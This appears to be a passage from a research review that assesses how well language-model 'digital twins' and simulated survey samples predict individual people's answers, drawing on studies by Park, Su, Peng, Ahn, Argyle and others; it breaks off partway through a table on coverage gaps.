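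In the games, where the material had almost no bearing on the question, none of the simulations predicted people's choices better than the sample average did. Simulations given hours of extra material did no better than those given five demographic facts. No participant had said how they would play, and the model found grounds for a guess in only 5.5% of cases.

### Objections to the interview study

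The latest version of the study also reports correlations across people, so it can be used to test Peng and colleagues' objection to correlations across questions. As the objection suggests, the correlations across people are much lower. For personality traits, the interview simulations' correlation is 0.83 within each person but 0.56 across people, where people's own retest correlation is 0.86. In the games, it falls from 0.48 to 0.11, against a retest correlation of 0.44. But 0.56 is far from zero, so an interview clearly helps a model tell which people are more anxious or outgoing.

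Some of the test questions were already in the interview. For example, the interview script includes, almost word for word, the survey question about whether your mother worked for pay for at least a year while you were growing up. This overlap adds about three points to the interview simulations' accuracy, which rises from 69.4% to 72.4% when the 27 removed questions are put back.

The simulations built from survey answers have a milder version of the same problem. Park and colleagues checked that no two survey questions were equivalent, but many are closely related. For example, a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage is given their answer about sex between teenagers. By Opus 5.5's count, people's other answers stated or implied 55% of the answers to be predicted. So the test is closer to filling gaps in a questionnaire than to answering questions about something new.

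The interview transcripts and the simulations built from them remain closed because life stories are hard to anonymise, so outsiders can't check what participants revealed or try a different model on the same interviews. Academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers and the simulations' predictions, which is enough to recalculate the scores, and the code is public.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, the start-up that sells AI twins of consumers, and a fourth owns shares in it. They disclose that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, and revised the study afterwards. The best check would be for an independent team to repeat the study with its own participants.

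### An hour of interview and 25 dilemmas

A smaller independent study had a much less encouraging result. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour. The interviewer asked ten open questions, each on a different psychological theme, and then three to five follow-ups based on what the person had written. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, which the researchers had adapted from psychology experiments and set in everyday scenes. Most of the dilemmas offered three or four courses of action.

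GPT-5 had to predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

| What GPT-5 had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The ten core answers | 39.5% |
| The core answers and follow-ups | 40.0% |
| *No model: the most common answer among the other participants* | 40.7% |

The interview made no measurable difference. With 46 people, the researchers can't exclude a small benefit, but their margins of error rule out one larger than about three points. Tailoring the follow-up questions didn't help either. Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, and predictions from those answers were about as accurate (39.4%) as predictions from the tailored ones (40.2%). Su and colleagues cite a preregistered marketing study in which twins built from adaptive AI interviews were no more accurate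 than twins built from static questionnaires.

GPT-5's errors could have come from overlooking relevant passages or from interviews that contained none. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine all 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had missed or misused evidence. When it quoted the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion, it tended to predict that people would follow rules and keep the peace when their actual choices were more pragmatic.

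An auditor that knows the person's actual choice can wrongly find evidence for it in the transcript, or wrongly find none. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which Opus 5.5 saw only the transcript and the dilemma. It found something relevant in 52% of cases, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 of 782. When there was relevant material, choosing the option it pointed to would have matched the person's choice 35% of the time, compared with 48% for choosing the most common answer in the same cases. A model from OpenAI repeated both audits with similar results, although no human checked any of the audits.

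Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies by which they decide. Someone may say that they value loyalty and honesty without revealing which they would choose when the two conflict. The evidence that interviews miss these policies is stronger than the evidence that they bring out traits. When GPT-5 saw the follow-ups as well as the core answers, it got better at guessing people's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality scheme. One of its two guesses was right for 54% of people, up from 33%. But it barely improved at telling whether people scored high or low on the Big Five, the five broad traits that most psychologists use, going from 60% to 62%.

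The topics of the interviews may help reconcile this result with Park and colleagues'. Park and colleagues' participants talked about work, religion and politics, which the General Social Survey also asks about. Neither team's participants talked about the kind of choice they would face in the games or the dilemmas, and neither interview helped predict those choices. Su and colleagues also used a shorter interview and a much smaller sample. They compared the predictions with a single set of answers, so some of the errors may come from people who would choose differently on another day.

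Su and colleagues suggest asking people about past occasions when they faced the same sort of trade-off. Their fixed follow-up questions did this to some extent, asking about things like a forced compromise or a rule the person had broken, but they didn't improve the predictions. The questions may have to be even closer to the decision. For a proxy that judges chatbot replies, that would mean asking which replies someone has liked and why, as He and colleagues did when they had annotators explain their verdicts aloud.

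### Five hundred questions

Toubia and colleagues designed the Twin-2K-500 dataset specifically for building twins. Its 500 questions cover more kinds of behaviour than an opinion survey does:

- 14 about demographics
- 279 from personality tests
- 85 that measure cognitive abilities
- 34 about economic preferences, such as patience and willingness to take risks
- 48 from experiments in behavioural economics
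- 40 from a study of prices

The twins had to predict the last two groups from the rest. This is harder than Park and colleagues' survey test because little in the persona closely resembles the questions being predicted. Knowing that someone is conscientious and good with numbers does little to help a model predict whether they would buy a particular product at a particular price.

The two tests count accuracy differently, so the 88% normalised accuracy of Toubia and colleagues' twins is not directly comparable with the similar score from Park and colleagues' first interviews. Comparing each with simple guesses is more informative. Toubia and colleagues' twins did worse than guessing the average answer to each question. Park and colleagues' best simulations beat guessing the most common answer by more than 13 points.

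Some of that difference may come from the models, since Park and colleagues used a much newer one. But GPT-4o also scored 12 points higher with the interviews and survey answers than with demographic facts. How closely the persona relates to the questions probably matters more. Hundreds of answers help when some are about the same subject as the questions, but a long record about other things can leave a model with little more to go on than the average.

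### Records that already exist

Few companies can ask each customer 500 questions, but many have years of survey answers on file. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether twins could be built from existing answers like these, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for 41 years and was not designed for this purpose. In 2023 alone, it recorded more than 900 answers per person on subjects such as work, family, spending and time use.

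The researchers held back 183 questions from the records of 500 participants and had three freely downloadable models predict the answers. They varied how much of each person's record they gave the model, whether the record came as raw questions and answers or as a written description, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

To decide which answers to include at each stage, they ranked the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread:

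entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log k

Each p is the share of people who chose one option, and k is the number of options. A yes-or-no question that splits people evenly has an entropy of 1. If 95% of people say yes, the entropy is 0.29, because most people give the same answer, which does little to tell them apart.

Predictions improved with every addition to the record, but the last quarter of the ranked questions helped much less than the earlier ones. With the full record, raw answers gave higher accuracy than the written portrait for all three models, whether or not they reasoned first. Park and colleagues' bullet-point summaries also did slightly worse than the transcripts, so summarizing is a reasonable way to save money but doesn't improve a twin. Reasoning before answering raised the correlation across people, meaning the models ranked them better, but it didn't make the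 answers more accurate on average.

The best accuracy was 78.8%, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the average that Peng and colleagues found for the Twin-2K-500 twins in new experiments. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. A model can predict a good deal about how someone spends a weekday from the fact that they work full time and have two small children. It is much harder to predict from people's records how they will react to an unfamiliar experiment.

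Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that companies no longer need specially collected data to build twins. Their results support this for companies whose records resemble the panel, a professionally run survey with 900 answers a year. The average customer database is less informative. A loyalty card, for example, records what someone bought but usually not their reasons or opinions, and the study did not test twins built from purchases.

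### What people write

Personal writing would be the most convenient source, since the person wouldn't have to answer any questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the Facebook posts of 125 people who had also taken a personality test. Each had written at least 25 posts, totaling 867 words per person on average. GPT-4 and three small open models read a person's posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The researchers turned the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on the Big Five and compared them with the person's real scores.

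They also had the models fill in the questionnaire without any posts. These are some of the average errors:

| Model and trait | With the posts | Without the posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, openness | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, openness | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma, neuroticism | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| Mistral, extraversion | 0.88 | 1.32 |

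The posts helped GPT-4 a little and Gemma not at all. Llama and Mistral improved a lot, but their answers without the posts were very inaccurate to begin with. Even with the posts, Llama's error on agreeableness was larger than Gemma's without them (0.57).

Many of these errors are smaller than those of the researchers' main baseline, which draws each person's score at random from the distribution in a large population. That baseline is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve with spread s, the average error is

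random draw: 2s ÷ √π ≈ 1.13s

always guessing the average: s × √(2 ÷ π) ≈ 0.80s

A random draw therefore has about 1.4 times the error of a constant guess, so a model can do better than a random draw just by giving everybody a typical score.

GPT-4's predictions of openness suggest that something like this happened. Its average error was only 0.50, but when Di Cursi and colleagues split the participants by their real scores, the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Half the participants scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open-minded will usually be close, but it will be badly wrong about the people who aren't. For those people, GPT-4 did worse than the random draw.

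GPT-4 was worse at inferring a person's traits from their posts than at answering the questionnaire from known traits. When given the person's real trait scores instead of the posts, it could produce fitting answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. Longer samples of a person's writing didn't reliably reduce the errors.

These are old models, and 867 words of status updates is very little text. Su and colleagues mention more promising results from years of public comments. But writing more deliberately about oneself doesn't seem to be enough either. Park and colleagues asked their participants to write a short self-portrait describing their background, personality and demographics as they might to a stranger. One wrote about loving family, travel and new restaurants. Opus 5.5 matched slightly fewer survey answers with these paragraphs than with five demographic facts, perhaps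 because people introducing themselves to a stranger tend to leave out their politics.

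## How much of what sets a person apart do digital twins recover?

Digital twins do best on questions close to the ones in their records, but much of their appeal lies in answering questions the person hasn't been asked yet. Peng and colleagues tested them on such questions in a 2026 *Science Advances* study. The 23 researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed 19 new studies on subjects that interested them and invited the people whose answers make up the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people joined at least one study.

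### Nineteen new studies

The studies measured 164 outcomes. Participants said how likely they were to share headlines such as "Authorities Scramble To Find Stolen Solid Gold Toilet", rated the creativity of ideas for apps, and gave their views on hiring algorithms, online privacy and taxes. The researchers preregistered the outcomes and the main scores, publicly recording them before collecting any data, so they couldn't pick favorable ones afterwards.

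Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with one person's survey record (about 128,000 characters) in the prompt. The twin then took the same studies as the person. If a study had several versions, the twin got the one the person had seen.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| *No model: random answers* | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
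| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers per person barely improved accuracy over demographic facts alone, but it did raise the correlation. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins' answers nearly always gave some indication of which people would answer higher than others. The relationship was weak, though. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between people's height and their intelligence.

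The twins weren't a dependable guide to average answers either. Their average missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n on this scale. Since 0.35² is about 0.12, asking eight to ten people would have estimated the human average about as well as running hundreds of twins.

### Why the correlation rose and the accuracy didn't

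Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people from similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, so the two pairs of twins are equally accurate, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

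The spread of the answers matters too. By Cronbach's formula, a predictor with a weak correlation should stay close to the average. With the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers turned down to its minimum, the twins' correlation rose slightly, to 0.23. At that setting, according to Ahn and colleagues, the twins' answers to a typical item varied 0.63 times as much as people's. If people's own spread counts as 1, and the twins have the right average, then

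average squared error = 1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.23 × 0.63 = 1.11

Predicting the item mean for everybody gives an error of 1. The twins' answers therefore vary too much for the information they contain about each person, even though they vary less than people's answers. If they varied only 0.23 times as much as people's answers, the error would fall to 0.95. These figures are rough because they combine averages over many items, but they show that a correlation of this size can improve accuracy only slightly, even with ideal calibration.

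A company could still use such twins to choose which hundred customers to invite to try a new service, since even a weak ranking of who would welcome it would be better than picking names at random. The company would learn much less about what any one of those customers would say.

### Five distortions

After seeing these results, Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five. They hadn't preregistered this analysis, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how large they are.

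They call the first one insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they stayed close to what GPT-4.1 would have answered anyway. These are the average distances from the twins with full records, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same model with demographic facts | 0.132 |
| The same model with an empty persona | 0.175 |
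| The actual person | 0.252 |

A good twin, they argue, should be closer to its human than to the empty persona. That is a demanding standard, because people's own answers vary. When Toubia and colleagues repeated their questions after four weeks, people's two sets of answers differed by about 0.18 on a similar scale. Even an excellent twin might therefore be about as far from its human as these twins were from the empty persona. Still, these twins' distance from their humans was 0.252, well above 0.18.

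The distance of 0.132 is part of the evidence for the second distortion, stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, describes this as answering as an average "woman" instead of an individual woman. The distance alone is weak evidence, since all three sets of answers came from one model and would share its tendencies however it used the records. One of the 19 studies gives more direct evidence. In it, conservative participants supported government regulation of prices less than liberal ones did, and the twins showed the same difference but exaggerated how strongly liberals supported it.

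Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's training text represents some groups better than others. The result for moderates may have a simpler explanation. A twin that stays near the middle of the scale will be most accurate for people in the middle, even if the model represents them no better than anyone else.

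The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more inclined than their humans to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They gave lower ratings to ideas they were told came from humans. Peng and colleagues call the twins both "pro-human" and "pro-technology". They chose these examples from 31 comparisons after seeing the results, and the labels are debatable, since support for public healthcare and price regulation could just as well count as left-wing.

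The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins knew far more than their human counterparts about fees and surcharges. Unlike the human participants, they also didn't show the well-known attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Peng and colleagues also mention the compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option, but neither the twins nor the human participants showed it.

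When the twins did behave irrationally, their behavior tended to match published findings more closely than their humans' behavior did. For example, the twins showed the default effect only in the classic question about organ donation, while their humans showed it only in a new question about green energy plans. In another study, the researchers reminded participants that accuracy matters before asking which headlines they would share. Earlier research had found that this reminder makes people share fewer false headlines. It did so for the twins but had no reliable effect on their humans.

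Researchers can't easily correct for such errors by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The human result fell within the margin of error of their average prediction in all five experiments, but the twins' result did so in only two.

### Taking an answer apart

A correlation of 0.20 would be less disappointing if people answered these questions more or less at random, because no twin can predict random answers. To test this, Ahn and colleagues split each answer three times. The first split separates the item mean from the person's deviation from it, which is what a twin is supposed to add. They made this split in four datasets and compared each model's accuracy with the accuracy of simply predicting the item mean.

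| Where the answers came from | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Share of deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study of 19 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | A fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean did better than the models every time, which is why Ahn and colleagues call the models "item-mean surrogates". The last column shows de-meaned R², the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations. GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest figure, but that figure is based on four questions. Most of it comes from the questions about ideology (21%) and party (19%), and the figure for patriotism was 0.05%.

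Ahn and colleagues' review of 77 papers confirms that this comparison is rare in earlier work. None of the six papers that they credit with testing individual answers reported the item mean as a baseline. One of the six, Dong and colleagues' test of personalised judges, didn't report how often the majority's choice on each survey question would have been right. Another predicts measurements of people's organs, not their opinions.

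The count of six out of 52 makes the field look a little more careless than it is, because it covers only papers that favour simulated respondents. Ahn and colleagues put 16 critical papers, including the mega-study, in a separate group and didn't grade the checks in those papers. They also added some papers by hand after their search, so the proportions don't describe the field as a whole.

The second split divides each deviation into a stable signal, which recurs when the person answers again, and noise, which doesn't. The third divides the stable signal in two. A person's average deviation over all the questions is the person signal. Whatever remains on a particular question is the person-by-item signal. Suppose Tomasz rates from 0 to 100 how much he likes three things:

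| | Jazz | Coriander | Camping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Person signal | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Person-by-item signal | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Noise | +4 | −3 | −1 |
| His answer today | 74 | 47 | 59 |

Tomasz rates things ten points higher than most people do, on average. Even after accounting for that, he is unusually fond of jazz and dislikes coriander more than most people do. If he rated the same things again next month, his ratings would differ only by random noise.

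A statistical model can estimate the sizes of these parts, which can't be observed directly, if many people answer the same questions twice. Ahn and colleagues used the 49 repeated items in Twin-2K-500 that had ordered scales. They calculated how much of each part the twins' predictions could account for, and how much each person's own earlier answers could.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation | Recovered by the person's earlier answers | Recovered by the twins |
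|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Noise is therefore a large part of what the twins miss, but stable variation is a larger part. About 61% of the variation in deviations is stable, and the twins explain 5.3% of the total, or about a twelfth of what they could. They are reasonably good at predicting who tends to answer high, but poor at predicting specific preferences, such as who likes jazz.

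The earlier answers reach only 58% because they contain noise of their own. If noise is equally strong on both occasions, you would expect an earlier answer to recover

54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5) = 59%

(The 37.5 leaves out a small part of the noise that shifts all of a person's answers together.) So the 58% adds little to what the stable share already implied. It also isn't a realistic target for a twin, because a twin is only useful for questions the person hasn't already answered. The repeated answers do show that people differ in lasting ways on particular questions, and that most of those differences were missing from the twins' predictions.

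If anything, the twins' figures overstate how useful their predictions are, because "recovered" here means a squared correlation, which doesn't measure whether the predictions are too high overall or too spread out. A researcher would have to correct both errors to make the predictions as useful as the percentages suggest.

### Richer records and newer models

Adding information about the person does help. In the mega-study, the share of deviations explained rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. The full record explained twice as much as the demographics, but two more percentage points is a small gain for two and a half hours of questions when the ceiling is perhaps 60%.

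A short summary of the person's test results, such as where they ranked on each personality trait, explained 2.5% under the same conditions. Peng and colleagues found that the summary did about as well as the full record on the scores they used, so how much a twin recovers depends somewhat on the measure.

Other models didn't improve on GPT-4.1. With full records, DeepSeek's R1 explained 3.4% of the deviations, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and GPT-5 2.2%. The last two were at a slight disadvantage because they ran with more randomness. GPT-4.1 itself dropped from 4.4% to 3.1% when the researchers restored its usual randomness. All of these models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. However, when Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 in their interview study, people's records improved the accuracy of both models by about the same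 amount.

### Training brought back the spread but not the person

If GPT-4.1's answers reflect its own tendencies too much, training it on real people's answers might correct this. Peng and colleagues trained it to fill in blanked-out answers in questionnaires from Twin-2K-500, then tested it on the new studies, which were not in its training data. Toubia and colleagues had trained the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 500 people's records. Ahn and colleagues compared both trained models with their original versions.

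| | Mega-study, before and after training | Twin-2K-500, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Correlation with the item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points of total variation | 4.3 → 1.7 | 5.7 → 0.5 |

After training, the mega-study twins varied almost as much as real people, but most of the extra variation did not match the real differences between people. The predictions were less informative about each individual than before, which a researcher who checked only the spread would have missed.

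Ahn and colleagues don't establish why this happened. One likely reason is that completing a questionnaire rewards a model for writing answers that some real person could have given. Realistic answers include random variation, which a model can imitate in general but can't predict for a particular person.

The training may also have gone badly. Peng and colleagues report that their model became worse at following instructions after training and often answered in the wrong format. With the randomness turned down, its average answers were off by 20 points out of 100, compared with 9 before training. With the usual randomness they were off by only 10, but the trained model still explained less of people's deviations than the untrained one (1.6% against 3.1%).

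Training on a far larger collection didn't help with individuals either. Centaur is a Llama model that another team trained on 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Given a summary of each participant, it explained 0.20% of the deviations in the mega-study, compared with 0.18% for the ordinary Llama model. This was a hard test for Centaur because it was trained on many people's choices but not trained to use a description of a person.

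These results don't rule out training as a solution. The reward model in *P-GenRM* learned to use people's past choices because its training rewarded it for predicting those people's other choices. Neither of the fine-tuned twins was trained in quite that way to answer new questions.

### What else was in the records?

The twins could be missing individual differences because the records don't contain them or because the model doesn't use what is there. To get an idea of which, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the same records. This standard statistical method gives every fact about a person a weight and penalises large weights to reduce the effect of coincidences in the data. The regression explained 9.0% of the deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did.

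The regression had a big advantage over the language model. For each question, it learned its weights from the answers of about four fifths of the participants, then predicted the answers of the rest. If anxious people disliked a certain headline, the regression could learn that from the data, while the language model had to infer it from general knowledge. Ahn and colleagues therefore present the regression as a measure of what the records contain, not as a fair competitor.

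The regression results point to both explanations. The records held at least two to three times as much information as the models extracted from them. But the regression explained only a quarter of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500, even though it could learn from other people's answers. A more flexible method might explain more, because this kind of ridge regression only adds up separate effects.

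Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Even after training on 650 people's answers to a question, it predicted everyone else's answers with a correlation below 0.29. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, and about 75 to match their accuracy. The most favourable way to look at the twins is that they can rank people on a new question, before anyone has answered it, about as well as a statistical model could after a survey of 180 people.

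Like the twins, XGBoost was only slightly more accurate with full records than with demographic facts. XGBoost has no stereotypes to draw on, so this suggests that the full records contained little more useful information for these questions. That weakens the argument that the twins' similar scores with full and demographic personas reveal stereotyping.

### A few questions account for most of the success

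Digital twins recover much more on some questions than on others, which the overall figure of one tenth does not show. In one part of Twin-2K-500, participants said how far they supported ten policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. Most of the other items came from experiments in which people saw different versions of a question. Each figure in this table is a percentage of the total variation in deviations on that set of questions.

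| Questions | Person-by-item signal present | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by the twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the signal on people's own policy views and less than a hundredth on the other 29 items, although people's answers to both were fairly stable. The records include party and ideology, which are good predictors of someone's policy views. They contain much less information relevant to how someone will react to a misleading number or an experiment about risk. The model may also be worse at using the relevant information it has for these other items, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

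Personal records helped more in a study where they were more relevant. According to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere interviewed 54 people and had models predict their views on public healthcare, surveillance and housing. For situations the interviews hadn't covered, giving GPT-4o the person's own interview raised its accuracy from 40% to 63%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 69%, while people asked again after two weeks matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time.

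Some of the remaining errors came from misjudging when people change their minds. When GPT-4o correctly predicted that someone's view on healthcare would shift, it got the direction right 89% of the time, but it was right about whether the view would shift only 49% of the time. Longer interviews didn't reliably help, and one Qwen model's accuracy in new situations fell from 62% to 59% as the interview went on. Someone can explain at length why they support public healthcare without revealing how large a tax rise would change their mind.

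### What the estimates assume

If some participants remembered their answers from four weeks earlier and repeated them to be consistent, the 61% figure is too high because it partly reflects memory rather than lasting opinion. The twins would then have done slightly better than it seems.

The estimate for the mega-study needs a further assumption, because its participants answered each question only once. Ahn and colleagues borrowed the 61.2% from Twin-2K-500. They subtracted the 13.4 points that they attributed to the person signal and divided what the twins recovered by the rest:

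4.31 ÷ (61.2 − 13.4) = 9.0%

Answers to new experiments may well be less stable than that. In Park and colleagues' economic games, people's choices correlated at only 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later. If 44% of the variation in the mega-study were stable, the twins would have recovered 14% of the person-by-item signal. If only 30% were stable, they would have recovered 26%. They would have missed most of the signal even then, but the estimate that they recovered a tenth of it depends on how stable the answers are.

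The name "person-by-item signal" can also mislead, because the signal includes anything that pushes a person's answers up on some questions and down on others, not just private quirks. Someone who backs every left-wing policy on a list and opposes every right-wing one may have an average deviation of zero. All of their politics then counts as person-by-item signal, although a single fact about them would predict it. In the mega-study, demographic facts alone recovered 3.1 points of person-by-item signal and none of the person signal, so some of the twins' success at predicting individuals comes from predicting how groups answer.

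### From survey answers to judgements of replies

Few of these questions resemble the task of a proxy judge. The closest are those in the mega-study that asked people to rate ideas or other content. The twins' correlations tended to be lower when participants had to evaluate something as good or bad. This is discouraging, but 19 studies are too few to separate the effect of asking for an evaluation from other differences between the studies.

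Judgements of chatbot replies may also contain a different mix of shared opinion, stable personal taste and noise. The scores of generic judges suggest that when many people judge the same pair, a large part of their verdicts is shared because one reply is better. Nobody knows how much of the rest is stable. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated and ranked assistants minutes apart, yet their favourite was the same only 69% of the time. If verdicts on close pairs are mostly noise, a proxy that gets them wrong misses less about a person than a twin that gets their politics wrong.

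Another difference is more hopeful. In Cao and colleagues' formula, a judge's choices depend on a few weights for qualities such as clarity and detail. If people's tastes work that way, their disagreements would show up as person-by-item signal, since a preference for short replies favours the first reply in some pairs and the second in others. But a few weights would explain most of that signal, and a model could learn them from past verdicts without needing a separate fact about the person for every question. The modest gains from showing judges a person's past choices suggest that learning a person's tastes is harder in practice. Measuring how much there is to learn would require a few hundred people to judge the same pairs of replies twice, several weeks apart.

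## Do simulated respondents vary as much as real people?

The members of a silicon sample have to disagree with one another roughly as much as real people do, though none of them has to answer like a particular person, as a digital twin does. If they disagree less, the sample makes the public look more united than it is, a fault researchers call homogenisation.

### Backstories from an election survey

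Argyle and colleagues made the original case for silicon samples in 2023. They used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each respondent's record into a short first-person backstory with facts such as the person's race, sex, age, party, ideology and church attendance. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text, for example by completing a sentence about whom the speaker had voted for.

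The researchers were testing for "algorithmic fidelity", which a model has if the links it has learned between ideas, attitudes and circumstances match those in a particular group of people. On this view, a model trained on millions of people's writing retains their different opinions rather than blending them into one average, and the right backstory can bring out the opinions of, say, older conservative women.

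GPT-3 did reproduce several patterns in the survey. For the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, its simulated votes correlated at about 0.9 or higher with the respondents' own. (This was a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous preference underlies each two-way choice and usually gives higher figures than an ordinary correlation.) The match was good within most social groups, but weaker for independents who leaned towards neither party. In another test, the backstory contained a person's real answers to several questions, and GPT-3 filled in a missing one. Pairs of answers were about as strongly related as in the survey.

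Both results are less impressive than they look. Party and ideology nearly determine how an American votes, and the backstories in the first test included both. In the second test, every prompt contained a different person's real answers, so real people supplied much of the variety in the responses.

### Good averages, little disagreement

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues challenged this optimism in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), using the same survey. They had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those of real respondents, but its individual ratings varied less across personas than real ratings did across people.

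Besides comparing averages, political scientists often use regression to estimate how much a rating changes with one fact about a person, such as party, when the other facts stay the same. About half of the estimates from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of the estimates that differed had the opposite sign. Small changes to the prompt's wording altered the distribution of answers. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period, so another researcher might not be able to reproduce a finding.

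Newer models haven't removed the problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated all 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. They gave 14 facts about each person, such as age, religion and job, to GPT-5.4, which answered 30 times as that person. They compared answers to 27 questions, eight about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether things like divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

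The researchers ran the survey two ways. In slow sampling, the usual method, the model gets one question or a small block at a time and starts afresh for each. In fast sampling, it answers the whole questionnaire at once. This took 3 seconds per respondent instead of 20 and cost half as much.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
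| Spread kept, as a share of the human standard deviation | 24% | 23% |
| Questions with no spread at all | 8 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| Answers identical to the real person's | 40–41% | 41–43% |

Fast sampling was no worse than slow sampling, but with both methods the simulated answers varied less than people's on every question. The 24% is a share of the standard deviation. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so 24% of the standard deviation is only about 6% of the variance.

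On benefit fraud, Singaporeans' answers averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2. All 60,360 simulated respondents answered 1. They were also unanimous about theft, bribery and terrorism. Some of the human spread on these questions may come from people who misread the scale or answered carelessly, and a researcher may not want to reproduce those errors. But such errors are a less convincing explanation for the difference on the death penalty, where people's answers were spread widely across the scale and the simulated answers had about a fifth of that spread.

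Too little spread also makes a sample look more reliable than it is. The usual measure of an average's uncertainty is

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of respondents)

If simulated answers have 0.24 times the spread of real ones, 1,000 of them give the same standard error as about 17,000 real answers (1,000 ÷ 0.24²). Their average can still be wrong by 0.4 standard deviations, which the standard error would not show.

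The simulated twins in Peng and colleagues' mega-study varied less than real people even with full survey records, which hold much more detail than a persona of 14 facts.

### Real people with no simulated counterpart

Simulated respondents can have the right spread of answers on every question and still combine those answers in ways that no real person does. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) therefore compares whole sets of answers, measuring how far each real person's answers are from those of the most similar simulated respondent.

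Suppose four people say whether they believe in God, in heaven and in hell, and whether they trust strangers. Two believe in all three and two in none, and one person in each pair trusts strangers. Here are their answers (Y for yes, N for no) beside those of two imaginary simulations. The distance between two people is the share of questions on which they differ.

| | Four sets of answers | Farthest that any real person is from the nearest match | Coverage gap |
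|---|---|---|---|
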